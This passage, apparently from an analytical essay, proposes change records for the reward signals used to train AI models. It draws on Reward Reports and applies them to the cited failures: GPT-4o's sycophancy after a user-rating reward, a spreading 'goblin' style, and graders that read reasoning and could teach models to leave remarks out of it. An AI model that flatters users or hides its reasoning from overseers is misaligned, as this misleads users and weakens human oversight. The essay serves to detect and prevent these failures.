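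According to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also name the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers, and cover dissenting views, the ability to roll back, and postmortems. He would like more people to have a veto, including technical staff and the board. He also doubts that completing every item on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. His doubt seems justified, since completing a list of precautions doesn't by itself show that they are enough.

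By 18 November 2026, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. Two days earlier, it had signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's team will have access to selected "training intervention records". The term suggests that OpenAI already logs changes made during training. However, thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

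A safety case covers a whole training run, and engineers may change the reward many times before and during that run. Tuning a grader to penalise exploits is itself a reward change and can have side effects of its own. The safety case must therefore refer to a record of each change, just as a chemical plant's safety analysis depends on its change records.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a document that records what a system is optimising for and how that changes after deployment. It has six sections:

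1. System details: who deploys the system, whom to contact, and the period during which the reward is in use.
2. Optimisation intent: the goal in plain words, the quantities in the reward, other quantities that people should watch, and known ways in which similar rewards have gone wrong.
3. Institutional interface: who is affected, and how they can contest a decision.
4. Implementation: how engineers built and scaled the reward, how they measure its parts, where the data comes from, and any tricks with a surprisingly strong effect.
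5. Evaluation: the tests before deployment, how well they predict real use, and the standards that the system must meet.
6. System maintenance: when to revise the report, which events force an earlier revision, and a change log.

The change log gives the date of each update, the reason for it, and what people have learned since the previous report. Gilbert and colleagues consider the log the main difference between these reports and model cards, which describe a model's properties and test results at one point in time. A series of model cards would show that a chatbot had become more agreeable, but not necessarily why its developers had added a new reward signal or what they had expected from it.

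Gilbert and colleagues' main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Users could give feedback on its responses, such as by marking one as inappropriate, which Meta intended to use in later updates. Gilbert and colleagues worked with the chatbot's designers and drew on the published documents about it. Their report raises questions that those documents did not settle together, including how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation. OpenAI had to answer similar questions over a weekend in April 2025.

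The other examples are a game-playing program, a film recommendation system and a traffic-control project. Gilbert and colleagues also maintain a public collection that others can contribute to. These examples show that the form suits very different systems, but they are weaker evidence that a company under commercial pressure would keep such a record up to date through years of frequent changes.

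The second section's distinction between rewarded quantities and other quantities to watch would have been especially useful for GPT-4o. Once thumbs-up ratings are part of the reward, they are no longer an independent check, so someone has to choose another.

### A record for one reward change

A full Reward Report is too long for an engineer who wants to change one reward weight. The shorter record below could go into the report's change log. In this invented example, engineers want to add a signal from user ratings to a chat model's reward.

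| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Formula and weights | 0.8 × main reward + 0.2 × user-rating score (before: main reward only) |
| Inputs the grader may read | The question and the final answer, without the reasoning |
| Grader version | Rating model 7, with its instructions and training data |
| Reason | Users dislike many answers that the main reward scores highly |
| Predicted effect | Fewer thumbs-down ratings; answers may become more agreeable |
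| Regression tests | The combined model agrees with false statements no more often than the last approved model |
| Approver | The head of model behaviour, who must answer testers' objections in writing |
| Rollback point | Model 41 with its reward and system prompt, and a list of all datasets that contain the new model's outputs |

With both weights written down, a reviewer can calculate before any training which answer the new reward would score higher. Suppose again that the main reward scores a candid answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and suppose the user-rating score is 0.50 higher for the flattering one. The new total is then higher for the flattering answer by 0.2 × 0.50 − 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.02. The two answers tie when the rating has a weight of one sixth, so a weight of 0.15 would keep the candid answer narrowly ahead.

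The predicted effects should include the most likely harm, because an engineer who has to name it will usually see which regression test is missing. The tests must run on the model that contains all the changes.

Engineers should have to complete this record only if the reward will train a model for release or if any of the resulting outputs may enter another model's training data. For routine adjustments, a company could approve a range of weights in advance, as with the insulin algorithms.

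### The record applied to the three failures

With the record, OpenAI would probably have caught the GPT-4o problem. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in this model for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it, so "more agreeable answers" was a predictable entry for a signal based on user approval. That entry would have called for a sycophancy test. OpenAI might still have approved the change, because it did have a warning from its testers and decided that the numbers outweighed it. Having to reply to the testers in writing would at least have made someone explain why good ratings were evidence against sycophancy, which would have been hard.

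The record would almost certainly not have helped engineers catch the goblins at the start. The reward was meant to encourage playful language, and nobody would have predicted gremlins or written a test for them. A more general test, comparing the model's style with and without the Nerdy instructions, might have detected that the personality was spreading. The record would have been more useful in November 2025, when the use of these words rose. Engineers could have searched the records for every reward introduced since the previous model and checked each one for a preference for goblins. The list of datasets would then have shown them which example answers to filter. Whether this would have been in time for GPT-5.5 depends on when its training began.

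For the graders that read the reasoning, a written record alone could have made matters worse. Its list of permitted inputs would have excluded the reasoning and misled everyone who consulted it, as Boeing's outdated safety analysis misled its readers. Software has to compare that list with what the grader receives. The simplest way is to use a program that passes only the listed fields to the grader and stops the run if any other text gets through. OpenAI's scan makes a similar comparison afterward and would then be a second check.

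### When nobody can read the reward

The most serious objection to such records is that they are modeled on ordinary software practice, where a reviewer can read a change line by line. Retraining a grader, which is a neural network with a vast number of parameters, may alter nearly all of them slightly, and no reviewer can tell from the numbers whether it now gives flattery higher scores. Even a mathematical distance between the old and new rewards would help only to a limited extent, as the fusion case showed. An approver may therefore sign off on a change that nobody understands.

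Engineers can check much of the record even if they cannot interpret the network, including which grader ran, what text it received, what weight its score had and which version to restore. The error with the reasoning was entirely of this checkable kind, and it affected several released models.

Reviewers can test the grader for preferences without looking inside its network. They could take 1,000 answers, write a second version of each with a flattering opening, and have the grader score both. If the grader has no preference, each version should win about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16. If the flattering version wins 620 times, the grader has a clear bias. The test takes few resources because engineers do not have to train a chat model first. OpenAI compared outputs with and without "goblin" in much the same way, but only after the models had shipped.

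Such tests find only the preferences that somebody thought to look for. Software could instead search for any word that is more common in high-scoring answers. If it checked 50,000 words and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, people would have to review 50 false alarms, which is tedious but feasible. It would probably have flagged "goblin", given how consistently the Nerdy reward favoured creature words.

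It is much harder to find a grader that teaches a model to leave something out. The remarks that disappear in Redwood's example would have occurred in only a few trajectories per million, and after training there would be none to count. Engineers need to test the grader earlier, while the model still makes such remarks. They can collect or write some, then score each trajectory with and without them. A grader that never receives the reasoning doesn't need this test, so the entry for permitted inputs deserves the strictest enforcement.
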